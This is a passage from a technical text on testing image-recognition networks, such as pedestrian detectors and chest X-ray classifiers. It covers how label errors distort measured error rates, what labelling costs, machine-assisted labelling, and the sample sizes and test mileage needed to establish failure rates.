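The tester must also decide how closely a predicted box has to match the labelled one. The usual measure, also used in the SMIRK tests, is *intersection over union* (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. A common threshold is 0.5. If the labelled box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, a predicted box of the same size shifted 4 pixels sideways has an IoU of (36 × 100) / (44 × 100), or 0.82. For a distant pedestrian whose box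 is 10 pixels wide and 25 tall, the same shift gives (6 × 25) / (14 × 25), or 0.43, which fails at a threshold of 0.5 but would pass at 0.4.

Here is how one imaginary detector would fare on one street image under two invented guides, both with an IoU threshold of 0.5:

| In the image, and what the detector did | Guide A | Guide B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Woman in full view, boxed | Correct | Correct |
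| Man 45% visible behind a car, visible part boxed | Label covers the visible part: correct | Label covers the whole body, IoU 0.45: one miss and one false alarm |
| Child 30 pixels tall, not boxed | Minimum height 40 pixels: not counted | Minimum height 25 pixels: one miss |
| Person on a poster, boxed | Posters ignored: not counted | Not a real person: one false alarm |
| Man sitting at a bus stop, boxed | Counts as a pedestrian: correct | Separate class: one false alarm |

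Under guide A, the detector finds all three labelled pedestrians and raises no false alarms. Under guide B, it finds one of three and raises three false alarms.

Which guide is better depends on how the car uses the boxes. If the braking system estimates distance from the point where a person's feet meet the road, the box needs to reach the feet even when a parked car hides them. If braking depends only on whether somebody is there, a box around the visible part is enough. A minimum height of 40 pixels is acceptable if a pedestrian appears taller than that by the time the car has to brake, which engineers can calculate from the camera's specifications and the braking distance.

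Real test results also depend on the guide. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled KITTI, trying to box every visible object, including those in the "don't care" areas. The number of objects rose by 60%, from 39,597 to 63,348. They then scored several detectors on both sets of labels by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a detector finds more of the labelled objects with fewer wrong boxes. RT-DETR-L, a detector trained on the original labels, fell from 78.5 to 27.3. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description, rose from 29.2 to 39.4, probably because many of its supposed false alarms were objects the original annotators had left out.

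Penquitt and colleagues conclude that the ranking of detectors stays largely stable when the labels change. That holds fairly well for three of the four datasets they relabelled, but on KITTI, Grounding DINO moved from fourth place to first, so a buyer choosing among these detectors for a car would have picked a different one under the new labels. Neither score is simply the right one, because a network trained on labels that leave out objects below a certain size has learned to ignore those objects.

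### How wrong labels distort a measured error rate

Labels can also be wrong under their own guide. Take a test with two possible answers, such as "collapsed lung present" or "absent". Let e be the share of images on which the network is wrong, and h the share on which the label is wrong, and suppose that the two kinds of error are independent. The test records a misprediction whenever the network and the label disagree. That happens if exactly one of them is wrong, because with only two possible answers, two wrong answers match:

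apparent error rate = e(1 − h) + (1 − e)h

If the network is wrong on 1% of images (e) and the labels are wrong on 2% (h), the test would record mispredictions on 0.98% + 1.98% = 2.96% of images, or 296 in 10,000. The network would be wrong on 98 of those images and the label on 198, so about two thirds of the apparent mispredictions would be label errors. On two further images, both would be wrong and the test would record a correct answer.

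Wrong labels also make improvements look smaller. If developers halve the network's true error rate to 0.5%, the apparent rate falls by only about a sixth, from 2.96% to 2.48%.

A tester who knows h can solve the equation for the true rate:

e = (apparent error rate − h) / (1 − 2h)

For 2.96% and an h of 2%, this correction gives the true rate of 1%. But it is sensitive to small errors in h. If the tester believes that h is 2.5%, the result is 0.48%, less than half the true rate. The tester needs to know the error rate of the labels more precisely when the network is more accurate.

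For a rare condition, a few wrong labels can ruin the measurement of sensitivity. Suppose 100 of 10,000 films show a collapsed lung and are labeled correctly, but 1% of the other 9,900, or 99 films, are mislabeled as positive. A perfect classifier would flag only the 100 true cases, so its measured sensitivity would be about 50%.

### When labellers and network make the same mistakes

Independence is a convenient assumption, but a doubtful one for images. A faint line at the edge of a lung is hard for a radiologist and for a network, and so is a pedestrian in dark clothes at night. A network may also have learned its mistakes from labels by the same people. If b is the share of images on which both are wrong, the general formula for two classes is:

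apparent error rate = e + h − 2b

If e stays at 1% and h at 2%, but 80 of the network's 100 true mispredictions fall on wrongly labelled images, the apparent rate drops from 2.96% to 1.4%, which is closer to the true 1%. However, only 20 of the 140 recorded mispredictions are real, and the other 80 real ones count as correct answers. If all 100 fall on wrongly labelled images, the apparent rate is exactly right at 1%, but every recorded misprediction is a label error and the test misses all the real ones. Once more than half of the label errors coincide with mispredictions, the test makes the network look better than it is.

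If mistakes are independent, testers who recheck the 296 disagreements would correct nearly all the wrong labels, since only two lie outside them. If mistakes are shared, the same recheck misses 80 wrong labels and the mispredictions they hide.

KITTI provides some evidence of how common shared mistakes are. In a 2025 audit, Penquitt and colleagues counted 330 pedestrians whom the original annotators had omitted or boxed badly, including only those at least 25 pixels tall whom the new annotators were fairly sure about. The YOLOX detector proposed boxes for at most 186 of them, so rechecking its proposals would have missed at least 144 (44%). With a looser definition of an error, detection methods missed up to 66%.

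### How many labels are wrong

The same audit covered 1,497 KITTI images with 896 original pedestrian labels. Penquitt and colleagues found 384 label errors under their default rules. In 228 of these, the pedestrian had no box, and in the other 156, the box had an IoU below 0.5 with the corrected one. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, a perfect detector tested on the original labels would therefore appear to make 384 false alarms and 156 misses.

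The rate of labelling errors depends heavily on what counts as an error. Penquitt and colleagues estimate that between 18% and 49% of pedestrians have a missing or badly placed label. The high estimate includes tiny pedestrians and people in "don't care" areas, whom the original annotators had left out on purpose. The low estimate excludes both and requires strong agreement among the new annotators. It would be lower still with a minimum height of 40 pixels instead of 25, for which their counts give 129 errors, or about 13% by the same formula.

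The 2026 audit applied a similar procedure to two datasets of street images, KITTI and Cityscapes, and two of everyday scenes, COCO and Pascal VOC. Experts then searched samples of the images for objects without a box and found that the original labels omitted 41.5% of visible objects in KITTI, 18.6% in Pascal VOC, 13.1% in COCO and 11.1% in Cityscapes. With a minimum height of 40 pixels and strong agreement among annotators, missing boxes fell to between 2.4% and 7.3% of the number of original labels. Under these criteria, badly placed boxes amounted to between 2.1% and 9.5%, and outnumbered missing ones in every dataset except Cityscapes.

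Labels with the wrong class are much less common. Experts judged the class to be wrong in 1.4% to 3.9% of the original labels they sampled, so the 2% in the calculation above is realistic. The samples were small, and the margins of error (3.4% ± 2.3 points for KITTI, for example) are too wide for the correction formula to help much in measuring an error rate near 1%.

After relabelling, the labels still omitted 11.6% of visible objects in KITTI and 3.8% in Cityscapes, and the object classes were no more accurate than before.

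### Re-examining disputed labels

Checking every label again would mean repeating most of the work, so testers look for the ones most likely to be wrong. For boxes, the obvious places to look are where a detector and the labels disagree. Penquitt and colleagues found in 2026 that only 0.4% to 2% of these disagreements were label errors, and most of the rest were bad predictions. Sorting the disagreements by the detector's confidence helped a great deal. At the best cut-off for KITTI, 57% of the boxes flagged for review were real label errors, and they included 62% of all the errors in the dataset. For Cityscapes, the figures were 28% and 44%. Three specialised methods that had looked good on artificial errors did worse than this simple sorting on all four datasets.

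Each disputed box then needs more than one further opinion. In the KITTI pedestrian audit, 11 people answered each of two questions about a box, and the team multiplied the two shares of yes answers. If 10 of 11 annotators say the object is a real human and 8 of 11 say the person is standing or walking, the box scores 0.91 × 0.73, or 0.66. It counts as a pedestrian at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8. Boxes with a lot of disagreement went to 11 more people for each question.

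A quicker recheck can make labels worse. When Penquitt and colleagues asked 11 people only whether the object was a pedestrian, the answers introduced several hundred new errors. They also found that low-quality relabelling added more errors than it removed. Tests of relabelling methods can miss these added errors. In *Isolating Noisy Labelled Test Cases in Human-in-the-Loop Oracle Learning*, Kapugama (2025) reversed some of the simulated human verdicts on faulty numerical programs, and for most programs the method identified more than 67% of the reversed verdicts. But the experiments assumed that the answer was always correct when a question was asked a second time.

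Reviewers tend to accept a proposed answer if they see one. In the 2026 audit, annotators' support for the proposed class of kitchen objects in COCO was 16.8 percentage points higher when they could see the proposal. The audit found no such effect for KITTI, where the classes are easier to tell apart. A radiologist who rechecks a film should therefore not see the old label or the classifier's score before giving an opinion.

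Some images stay disputed after all this, like the 17 lung nodules that only one radiologist supported. Leaving them out makes the test easier, because they are often the ones a network is most likely to get wrong. A tester can keep them and calculate the error rate twice, first counting the network as right on all of them and then as wrong on all of them. If 50 of 1,000 films remain disputed and the classifier is wrong on 10 of the other 950, its error rate is between 1% and 6%.

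## What labelling a test set costs

Extra readers, discussions and rechecks make labels more reliable, but each of them takes paid time. This formula gives the cost of labelling a test set once:

cost = N × [a + w × (k × t × (1 + r) + q)] + F

N is the number of images and a is the cost of obtaining one. Each of k people spends t hours labelling an image and is paid w per hour. A share r of the images is labelled a second time, and quality checks take another q hours per image. F covers the remaining costs, such as writing the labelling guide and training and managing the labellers.

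If three radiologists each spend two minutes labelling a film for the chest X-ray classifier, each film takes six minutes of reading. If 5% of films are read again by all three and quality checks average half a minute per film, the average rises to 6 × 1.05 + 0.5, or 6.8 minutes, and 10,000 films take 1,133 hours. At an assumed 150 US dollars an hour, the labels cost 170,000 dollars, excluding a and F. If 1% of the films show a collapsed lung, that is 1,700 dollars for each collapsed-lung case.

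The internal costs of labelling can exceed the fee paid to an outside firm. Wu (2024), in *Reducing the Cost of Test Data Labelling for Deep-Learning Systems*, cites an estimate that companies spend two dollars internally for every dollar they pay a labelling firm. The figure is second-hand and may not fit a given project, but it is a reason to budget for internal costs as well as the firm's invoice.

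### How long a street image takes

Labelling time depends mainly on how detailed the labels have to be. *Weakly- and Semi-Supervised Panoptic Segmentation* (2018) allows one second for naming a class that appears in an image and seven seconds for drawing a box. Cityscapes images show an average of 17.9 people and vehicles each, so drawing boxes around all of them takes about two minutes per image at that rate.

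A 3D box, which also records how far away an object is and which way it faces, takes longer. *Weakly Supervised 3D Object Detection from Lidar Point Cloud* (2020) cites about 114 seconds per object to draw one by hand. With *ToosiCubix* (2025), a method that works from a single camera image, labellers needed 67 to 70 seconds per vehicle. They spent most of this time marking and naming parts, such as a rear left wheel.

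The most detailed labels give a class to almost every pixel. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016) reports that labelling 5,000 images this way took more than an hour and a half per image, including quality control. Another 20,000 images got coarse outlines in under seven minutes each. For BDD100K, another driving dataset, *Urban Scene Semantic Segmentation with Low-Cost Coarse Annotation* (2022) reports 75 minutes per image for detailed labels and 7 minutes for coarse ones, based on only ten images of each kind.

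More recent work has not necessarily been faster. Labelling the 2,500 driving images in *MUSES* (2024) took 11,827 hours, or about 4.7 hours per image. Easy images took three hours and the hardest took 8 hours 40 minutes. A different person checked for mistakes after each of two rounds of drawing, and these checks took 44% to 50% of the time.

Here is what one person's work on an image with 18 people and vehicles would cost at an assumed 15 dollars an hour:

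| Label | Working time | Labour cost in dollars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One class name | 1 second | less than 0.01 |
| 18 boxes | 2.1 minutes | 0.53 |
| Coarse outlines | 7 minutes | 1.75 |
| 18 3D boxes, by hand | 20 to 34 minutes | 5.00 to 8.60 |
| Every pixel, at the Cityscapes rate | 90 minutes | 22.50 |
| Every pixel, at the average MUSES rate | 4.7 hours | 71 |

The pedestrian detector outputs boxes, so box labels are enough to test it, and they cost about a fortieth as much as Cityscapes' full outlines. For a network that outputs outlines, coarse outlines may be enough for some tests. In Cityscapes, 97% of the pixels with a coarse label had the same class in the full outlines. Coarse outlines are less accurate mainly at the edges of objects.

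### The price of one second of video

Carmakers rarely publish what they pay for labels. In *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020) could not disclose Hyundai's costs, so they calculated what the labelling would cost at Google Cloud's public prices. They wanted to show how much money was at stake because they were testing a way to avoid labelling images that the network would probably get right.

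Google charged $0.87 for each segment that one worker outlined. Hyundai's images typically contained five to ten segments, and Kim and colleagues assumed three workers per image, so each image needed 15 to 30 paid outlines. At 24 frames a second, one second of video needs 360 to 720 outlines and costs $313 to $626 to label, which they round to between $300 and $600.

Few testers would label every frame, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. At the same prices, labelling two frames a second would cost about 26 to 52 dollars per second of video. The study's first test set of 2,186 images would have cost between about 28,500 and 57,000 dollars to label.

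Those prices no longer apply because Google Cloud shut down one of its labelling services in October 2024 and the other in January 2025. It now refers customers to partner companies.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, still publishes prices for its own labelling service. AWS's *PublicWorkforceTaskPrice* lists what a customer can pay a worker on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Pay for one worker to label one image starts at 1.2 cents for naming a class and 3.6 cents for drawing boxes, and ranges from 84 cents to 1.20 dollars for outlining at pixel level. The default is five workers per image for boxes and three for the other two tasks, according to *Enhanced data labeling*. With these defaults, the lowest pay per image is about 4 cents for a class, 18 cents for boxes and 2.52 dollars for outlines. AWS also charges a fee for each image, according to *Amazon SageMaker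 AI pricing*.

At two frames a second, outlines would cost 5 to 7 dollars in pay per second of video, far less than the 26 to 52 dollars at Google's old prices. AWS's list is a guide to the price of quick work, so the difference does not show that careful outlines have become cheaper. A worker who spent 90 minutes on an image, as in Cityscapes, would earn at most 80 cents an hour, while a coarse outline that took seven minutes would pay about 10 dollars an hour at the top price. AWS's customers can also hire specialist labelling firms, which set their own prices.

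### Why a radiologist's label costs more

A person reading a chest film for a test could otherwise be reading films for patients. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), a study of when automation is cost-effective, accounts for this by pricing a label for a visual task at what the worker would normally earn while making the judgment. At the assumed 150 dollars an hour, one two-minute reading costs 5 dollars and three cost 15. The same 15 dollars would pay one ordinary worker to draw about 500 boxes around pedestrians.

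The two minutes and the pay are both assumptions, and the cost rises in proportion to each. A tester can replace the two minutes with a measured time by timing radiologists on a few dozen films before setting a budget. The films should include difficult ones, because long discussions of a few films can take more time than labelling many normal ones.

The number of readings grows quickly when a study uses several readers. In the lung-scan project described earlier, four radiologists each read 1,018 CT scans twice, for a total of 8,144 readings. If each reading took ten minutes, the work would take about 1,360 hours and cost 204,000 dollars at the same assumed pay. Hiring more people would finish the work sooner but would not reduce the total cost, and few people are qualified to do it.

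### Why the bill comes back

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* includes a formula for data that a company has to keep renewing. It is meant for training data but works for test sets too:

total cost = p × D + Σ κ × p × D / (1 + d)ᵗ, summed over the years t = 1 to L

Here p is the price of collecting and labelling one image, D the number of images, κ the number of complete renewals per year and L the number of years. The discount rate d makes a dollar spent later count for less than one spent now. If the X-ray set costs $170,000 and the tester renews it once a year for five years, the total at a 5% discount rate is about $906,000.

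Whether the whole test set has to be replaced depends on what has changed. A new camera needs new images, and the old bounding boxes will not fit them if the camera has a different lens or position. A hospital that buys a new scanner needs images from that scanner, with new readings. Testers can still use the old test set to check whether a new version of the network works with the old equipment.

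Changing a label definition can cost almost nothing or nearly as much as labelling the test set again. If the minimum height for a pedestrian rises from 25 to 40 pixels, a program can remove the smaller boxes. If it falls from 40 to 25, somebody must search every image for people the first labellers left out. If sitting people become a separate class, labellers only have to recheck the existing boxes, provided the old guide counted sitting people as pedestrians.

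Distribution shift, such as the poorer photographs from the Thai eye clinics, also requires new labels. A tester can often detect the shift without labels, but needs labels for some of the new images to measure how well the network performs on them.

Repeated use also makes a test set less reliable, even if the outside world stays the same. Suppose developers try 20 versions of a network, all of which are wrong on 5% of images, and test each version on the same 1,000 images. The measured error rates will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. If the versions make their errors independently, the lowest measured rate will be about 3.7% on average. Developers who choose that version will wrongly think they have removed a quarter of the errors. Real versions share many of their errors, which weakens the effect, but a team may also try hundreds of versions, which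 strengthens it. To avoid this bias, the tester has to keep a labelled set away from the developers and replace it once its results have influenced their choices.

### Letting software do the first draft

Software can propose labels for people to correct. Help from a detector cut the time to label a 3D box from 114 seconds to 30, according to earlier work cited in *Weakly Supervised 3D Object Detection from Lidar Point Cloud*. *Leveraging Pre-Trained 3D Object Detection Models For Fast Ground Truth Generation* (2018) reports 3.7 seconds per box on KITTI. Labelling took longer on the researchers' own recordings, about 6 seconds per box, partly because the laser scans and camera images were poorer and people had to search longer for objects.

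When people only have to judge proposed objects, the estimates fall further. *Open-Vocabulary Models and Label Propagation for Uncertainty-aware Pseudo-Labeling of Object Detection Datasets* (2026) estimates that judging every object in its COCO images would take 27.2 hours, less than 3% of the time for fully manual labelling. The calculation multiplies the number of objects by the median answer time, 1.14 seconds. The estimate is probably too low, because a median doesn't reflect how long people spend on the hardest objects. It also assumes one answer per object, whereas the KITTI pedestrian audit collected 11 answers to each question.

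Labellers can reuse work across the frames of a video. For *MESSI* (2025), a set of aerial city images, software carried each outline over to the next overlapping image, and labellers adjusted it there. For *KITTI-360* (2021), labellers worked on about 240 frames at a time in a shared 3D scene. Each batch took about three hours, or 45 seconds per frame, compared with 90 minutes for a Cityscapes image. However, 240 frames from one street are much less useful to a tester than 240 images from different streets, because the frames show many of the same parked cars and people. A detector that misses someone in one frame is likely to miss the same person in the next.

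Other systems label some or all of the images without people. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025) uses a detector to label whole training sets in about 1/5,000 of the time people would need, at about 1/100,000 of the price of a paid service. If such labels were used as a test oracle, they would only show where the detector being tested disagrees with the detector that made the labels.

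AWS's labelling service trains a network on the first human labels, uses it to label the images it is most confident about, and sends uncertain ones to people. In one of its own examples, AWS labelled 392 of 1,000 images automatically, which cut the cost by 27%, from 260 dollars to 189.

The labels may not be accurate enough for a test, though. AWS aims for an accuracy of at least 95% for automatic class labels and a mean IoU of 0.6 for automatic boxes, and customers cannot change either target. If 5% of the labels are wrong and the network under test independently misclassifies 1% of images, its apparent error rate would be 5.9%. Many automatic boxes could have an IoU with the true box below the usual threshold of 0.5, and a detector that drew the true box would then be marked wrong.

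### OPAL and its accuracy target

In *Effort-Optimized, Accuracy-Driven Labelling and Validation of Test Inputs for DL Systems*, Amini, Sabetzadeh and Nejati (2025) present OPAL, a method that lets the tester set the label accuracy and aims to reach it with the least human work. They argue that test sets need near-perfect labels, whereas training can often tolerate about 10% wrong ones.

OPAL works in four steps:

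1. It picks a varied sample of the images, and people label them.
2. Three classifiers of different designs, already trained on other images, learn from part of this sample.
3. An optimisation program uses the rest of the sample to find a weight for each classifier. It chooses the weights that send the fewest images to people while keeping the accuracy on this part at or above the target.
4. The classifiers examine all the remaining images. OPAL labels an image automatically if all three give the same answer and their weighted confidence is high enough. People label the others.

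With confidences θ and weights ω, the condition for "high enough" is:

ω₁θ₁ + ω₂θ₂ + ω₃θ₃ > 1

If each weight is 0.4 and each classifier is 90% confident, the sum is 1.08 and OPAL accepts their shared answer. If one classifier's confidence drops to 60%, the sum is 0.96 and a person labels the image.

Amini and colleagues tested OPAL on nine sets of images, including handwritten digits, clothes, house numbers, faces and utility poles. With 15% to 35% of the images labelled at the start and a target accuracy of 100%, OPAL reached an average accuracy of 98.8%, with people labelling 44.2% of the images. Other methods averaged no more than 94.5% with the same amount of human labelling. The savings varied a lot between sets. Across all settings with three classifiers, people had to label 27% of the handwritten digits but 65% of the house numbers.

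They also used OPAL to decide whether an artificially altered image was still a valid test. In one example, an image generator asked to add rain to a photograph of a utility pole treated parts of the pole as people and gave them umbrellas. On three datasets, OPAL needed an average of 28.8 percentage points less human checking than four existing methods and was 4.5 points more accurate. Retraining on people's answers as they came in reduced human effort by about another 4.5 points.

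The target applies only to the sample used to choose the weights, so OPAL can't guarantee that the rest will meet it. The experiments used the datasets' existing labels in place of human answers, so those answers were always counted as correct and only automatic labels could be wrong. Of all the labels, 55.8% were automatic and 1.2% were wrong, which means about 2% of the automatic labels were wrong.

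None of the nine datasets was medical, and none required boxes around objects. If OPAL did equally well on the 10,000 chest films, it would save about $95,000 of the $170,000 but leave 120 wrong labels in a set with only 100 collapsed lungs. The test could therefore be useless for measuring sensitivity even with an average label accuracy of 98.8%.

### Do corrected labels keep the machine's mistakes?

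People correcting a machine's labels can miss its mistakes. They can easily overlook a missing box because there is nothing on the screen to correct, and a proposed class can sway them, as happened with COCO's kitchen objects. This objection to machine-assisted labelling is stronger for hidden or ambiguous objects than for a clearly visible pedestrian with a crooked box.

With OPAL, nobody checks the automatic labels. Amini and colleagues asked an independent person to label 1,936 images that OPAL had labelled wrongly, without showing them OPAL's answers. This person's answer also differed from the recorded label for 561 images (29%), perhaps because the image was unclear or the recorded label was itself wrong. A human check would have caught the other 71%. But a tester does not know which automatic labels are wrong, so they would have to check them all, which would cancel the saving.

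Labelling mistakes do the most harm when the network under test makes the same ones, because the test then counts its wrong answers as correct. This is more likely if the same network, or one with similar training, proposed the labels, so a tester should use an unrelated network to propose them. An unrelated network will still share some mistakes, since some images are hard for any network.

To measure how many wrong labels remain, people can label a random sample without seeing the machine's proposals. For 500 chest films at six reader-minutes each, this would cost 7,500 dollars. If 10 of the 500 machine-assisted labels are wrong, the estimated label error rate is 2%, plus or minus about 1.2 percentage points. A sample of this size is enough to reject a poor set of labels, but not to measure the error rate of a network that is wrong on only 1% of films.

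## Measuring a failure rate: how many labelled tests are needed

A test on labelled images counts the network's mispredictions, but a hospital or carmaker wants to know how often the network will be wrong on unlabelled images. The number of labels needed to find this out depends on how rare mispredictions are supposed to be.

### A test without a single misprediction

Suppose the pedestrian detector makes no misprediction on n test images. The images are independent of each other and come at random from the detector's *operating conditions*, the mix of inputs that it meets in use. If its true misprediction rate is p, the chance of such a flawless run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on p, a tester looks for the rate at which a flawless run would happen only 5% of the time:

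(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. After 300 tests without a failure, the tester can claim a failure rate below 1%. Claiming a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. For the chest X-ray classifier, at six reader-minutes per film, that is 3,000 hours of reading, or $450,000 at the $150 an hour assumed earlier.

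One in 10,000 is also less strict than it sounds, because a network processing 10 camera images a second would make a misprediction about every 17 minutes at that rate.

If the tester allows k mispredictions, the bound comes from the chance of seeing k or fewer:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i = 0 to k

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, this gives:

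| Mispredictions allowed | Tests needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 32% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 39% |
| 5 | 105,100 | 57% |

The last column shows that a network can meet the limit and still be likely to fail the smallest test. A network with half the allowed failure rate would fail the 30,000-image test more than three times out of four. A network would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 120,000 to have a 78% chance of passing.

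Before testing starts, the tester has to choose how many mispredictions to allow. Someone who sees one misprediction in the first 30,000 tests may be tempted to carry on to 47,400 and apply the second row. Allowing this would let a network exactly at the limit pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, and further extensions would raise that percentage again.

All of this assumes correct labels. At the 2% label error rate used earlier, even a perfect network would appear to make 600 mispredictions in 30,000 tests.

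### Estimating sensitivity when the disease is rare

An overall misprediction rate is not very informative for the X-ray classifier. If 1% of films show a collapsed lung, a classifier that never flags anything is wrong only 1% of the time. The hospital needs to know the sensitivity, and only films that show a collapsed lung help to measure it.

If the sensitivity is s and the tester wants to know it to within d either way with 95% confidence, the number of true cases needed is:

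n = 1.96² × s(1 − s) / d²

Measuring a sensitivity of about 90% to within 3 percentage points takes 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 385 cases. The number of films somebody has to read then depends on the *prevalence*, the share of films that show the condition. At a prevalence of 1%, finding 385 cases takes about 38,500 randomly drawn films. At six minutes each, reading them takes 3,850 reader-hours and costs about $578,000.

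The set of 10,000 films costed earlier at $170,000 would contain about 100 cases, enough to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within 6 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

Most of the films read in such a test add very little information. Besides the 385 cases, the tester would have about 38,100 films without a collapsed lung. If the classifier's specificity (the share of these films that it leaves unflagged) is near 95%, the tester could estimate it to within about 0.2 percentage points, which is more precision than almost anyone needs.

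### Adding known cases

Hospitals already hold many films on which a radiologist reported a collapsed lung. A tester can search the reports to find 385 of these films, then add 385 films without a collapsed lung. Adding known cases like this is called *enrichment*. Reading the 770 films again takes 77 hours instead of 3,850, and the margin for specificity is still only about 2 points.

Enrichment changes the prevalence, so some results from the enriched set do not apply to the clinic. Take a classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. In the enriched set, about 95% of the films it flags show a collapsed lung. Among 10,000 ordinary films with a prevalence of 1%, it would flag 90 true cases and 495 healthy films, so only 15% of its flags would be correct. The tester can calculate the 15% figure from the sensitivity, the specificity and the 1% prevalence, but cannot measure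 it directly on the enriched set.

The more serious problem, as with biopsies, is that the known cases leave out those that radiologists missed. Suppose 10,000 films contain 100 collapsed lungs, and the original reports mention 80 of them. The 20 that the radiologists missed are probably the faint ones. If the classifier detects 76 of the 80 and 10 of the 20, its true sensitivity is 86%, but a test set built from the reports would give 95%. Collecting more cases in the same way would narrow the margin of error but leave the estimate about nine percentage points too high.

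To correct this, the tester also has to look for collapsed lungs among the films with normal reports. Only 20 of the 9,920 such films in the example show the condition, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about two. Later CT scans can help find some of the others, with the gaps described earlier. The classifier's scores can help find more, but not the cases that both it and the radiologists missed.

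### Testing by the mile

The problem is larger for whole vehicles, because the failures that matter most are much rarer than mispredictions. Researchers worked out the consequences for safety-critical software long before anyone applied them to neural networks. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers systems such as flight controls, for which designers may aim for one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing that a system meets this target takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. One test computer would need about 340,000 years, and 10,000 running in parallel would need 34.

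Butler and Finelli argued that testers can't avoid this testing by building several versions of a system and multiplying their failure rates, because confirming that the versions fail independently would take just as much testing. For example, if a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, multiplying their rates to conclude that the car would miss only one in a million is valid only if the two fail independently.

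Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a flawless test says about the future. If nothing but the test favours one failure rate over another, then after t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of a further t hours without one is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50% chance of running for the next 1,000 without failure. For a 99% chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours, it would first need 99,000 failure-free hours. Other evidence, such as the record of similar systems, can raise these chances, but it would have to be very strong to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

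For cars, the standard calculation is from 2016, by Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*. They took the US rates for human drivers in 2013 as benchmarks and asked how far driverless cars would have to go to match or beat them:

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without any such event to show a rate no higher | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
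| Miles to measure that rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show that a fleet is better, if it is 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 275 million miles are the 3/n rule again, with n in miles. For the next row, Kalra and Paddock show that measuring a rate to within 20% takes about (1.96/0.2)², or 96, events, however rare the events are. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. The last row uses this formula, where λ₀ is the human rate and λ the fleet's:

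n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ))²

The two numbers in the numerator stand for 95% confidence and an 80% chance that the test will detect the difference. The required distance grows very quickly as the fleet's rate approaches the human one. Detecting a 5% improvement in the death rate would take 215 billion miles.

The first row depends heavily on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock say carmakers sometimes use 50% for components, and at that level about 64 million miles without a death would be enough. But a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would then pass half the time.

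In 2016, even 275 million miles of test driving seemed impractical. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would have taken 12.5 years, and Google's whole fleet had covered 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015. By October 2025, Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, was driving about two million miles a week. At that pace, 275 million miles would take two years and eight months, and the 11 billion miles would take more than a century.

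### What Waymo's mileage supports

Waymo has used this mileage to compare its driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues reported that the driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

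The distance is long enough to support claims about injuries. At the national human rate in the table, 56.7 million miles would produce about 44 reported injuries, so a reduction of that size is very unlikely to be luck. The same distance would produce only 0.6 deaths. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the average human driver would have a 54% chance of having no deaths over that distance, so the mileage cannot show that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths.

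Waymo's own staff did the study behind the injury figures, and its result depends on the human benchmark. Drivers do not report every crash, and one estimate of the true totals that Kalra and Paddock cite raises the human figures from 77 to 103 injuries and from 190 to 382 crashes per 100 million miles. The benchmark also changes over time. The US death rate, for example, was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

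The mileage comes from the streets and weather of the cities where the cars drove, so it is weak evidence of how safe they would be in a first winter in a snowy city, or in rare situations within the same cities. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses in autumn 2025 without a collision, so an injury rate would not have revealed the problem. A fleet could injure fewer people overall and still be more dangerous for children near buses. Phil Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, argued that concentrated risks of this kind matter as well as the net failure rate. His examples include negligent driving and the transfer of risk from one group to another.

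None of these figures gives the pedestrian detector's misprediction rate either. To estimate it, the tester has to return to labelled images and get more information from each label.

### Labelling uncertain images more often

The *test pool* is the set of images a tester chooses from, and the *labelling budget* is the number the tester can label. Suppose the pool holds 10,000 films, the budget is 300, and 1,000 of the films are uncertain, meaning that the classifier's scores for them are close to its threshold. The tester labels 150 films at random from the uncertain group and 150 from the other 9,000, and finds 30 mispredictions in the first sample and one in the second.

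Adding these up gives 31 mispredictions in 300 films, or 10.3%. This is far too high, because uncertain films make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the pool. The tester has to weight each group's rate by its share of the pool:

0.1 × 30/150 + 0.9 × 1/150 = 2.0% + 0.6% = 2.6%

The *standard error*, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one sample to another, is:

√(Σ W² × p(1 − p) / n)

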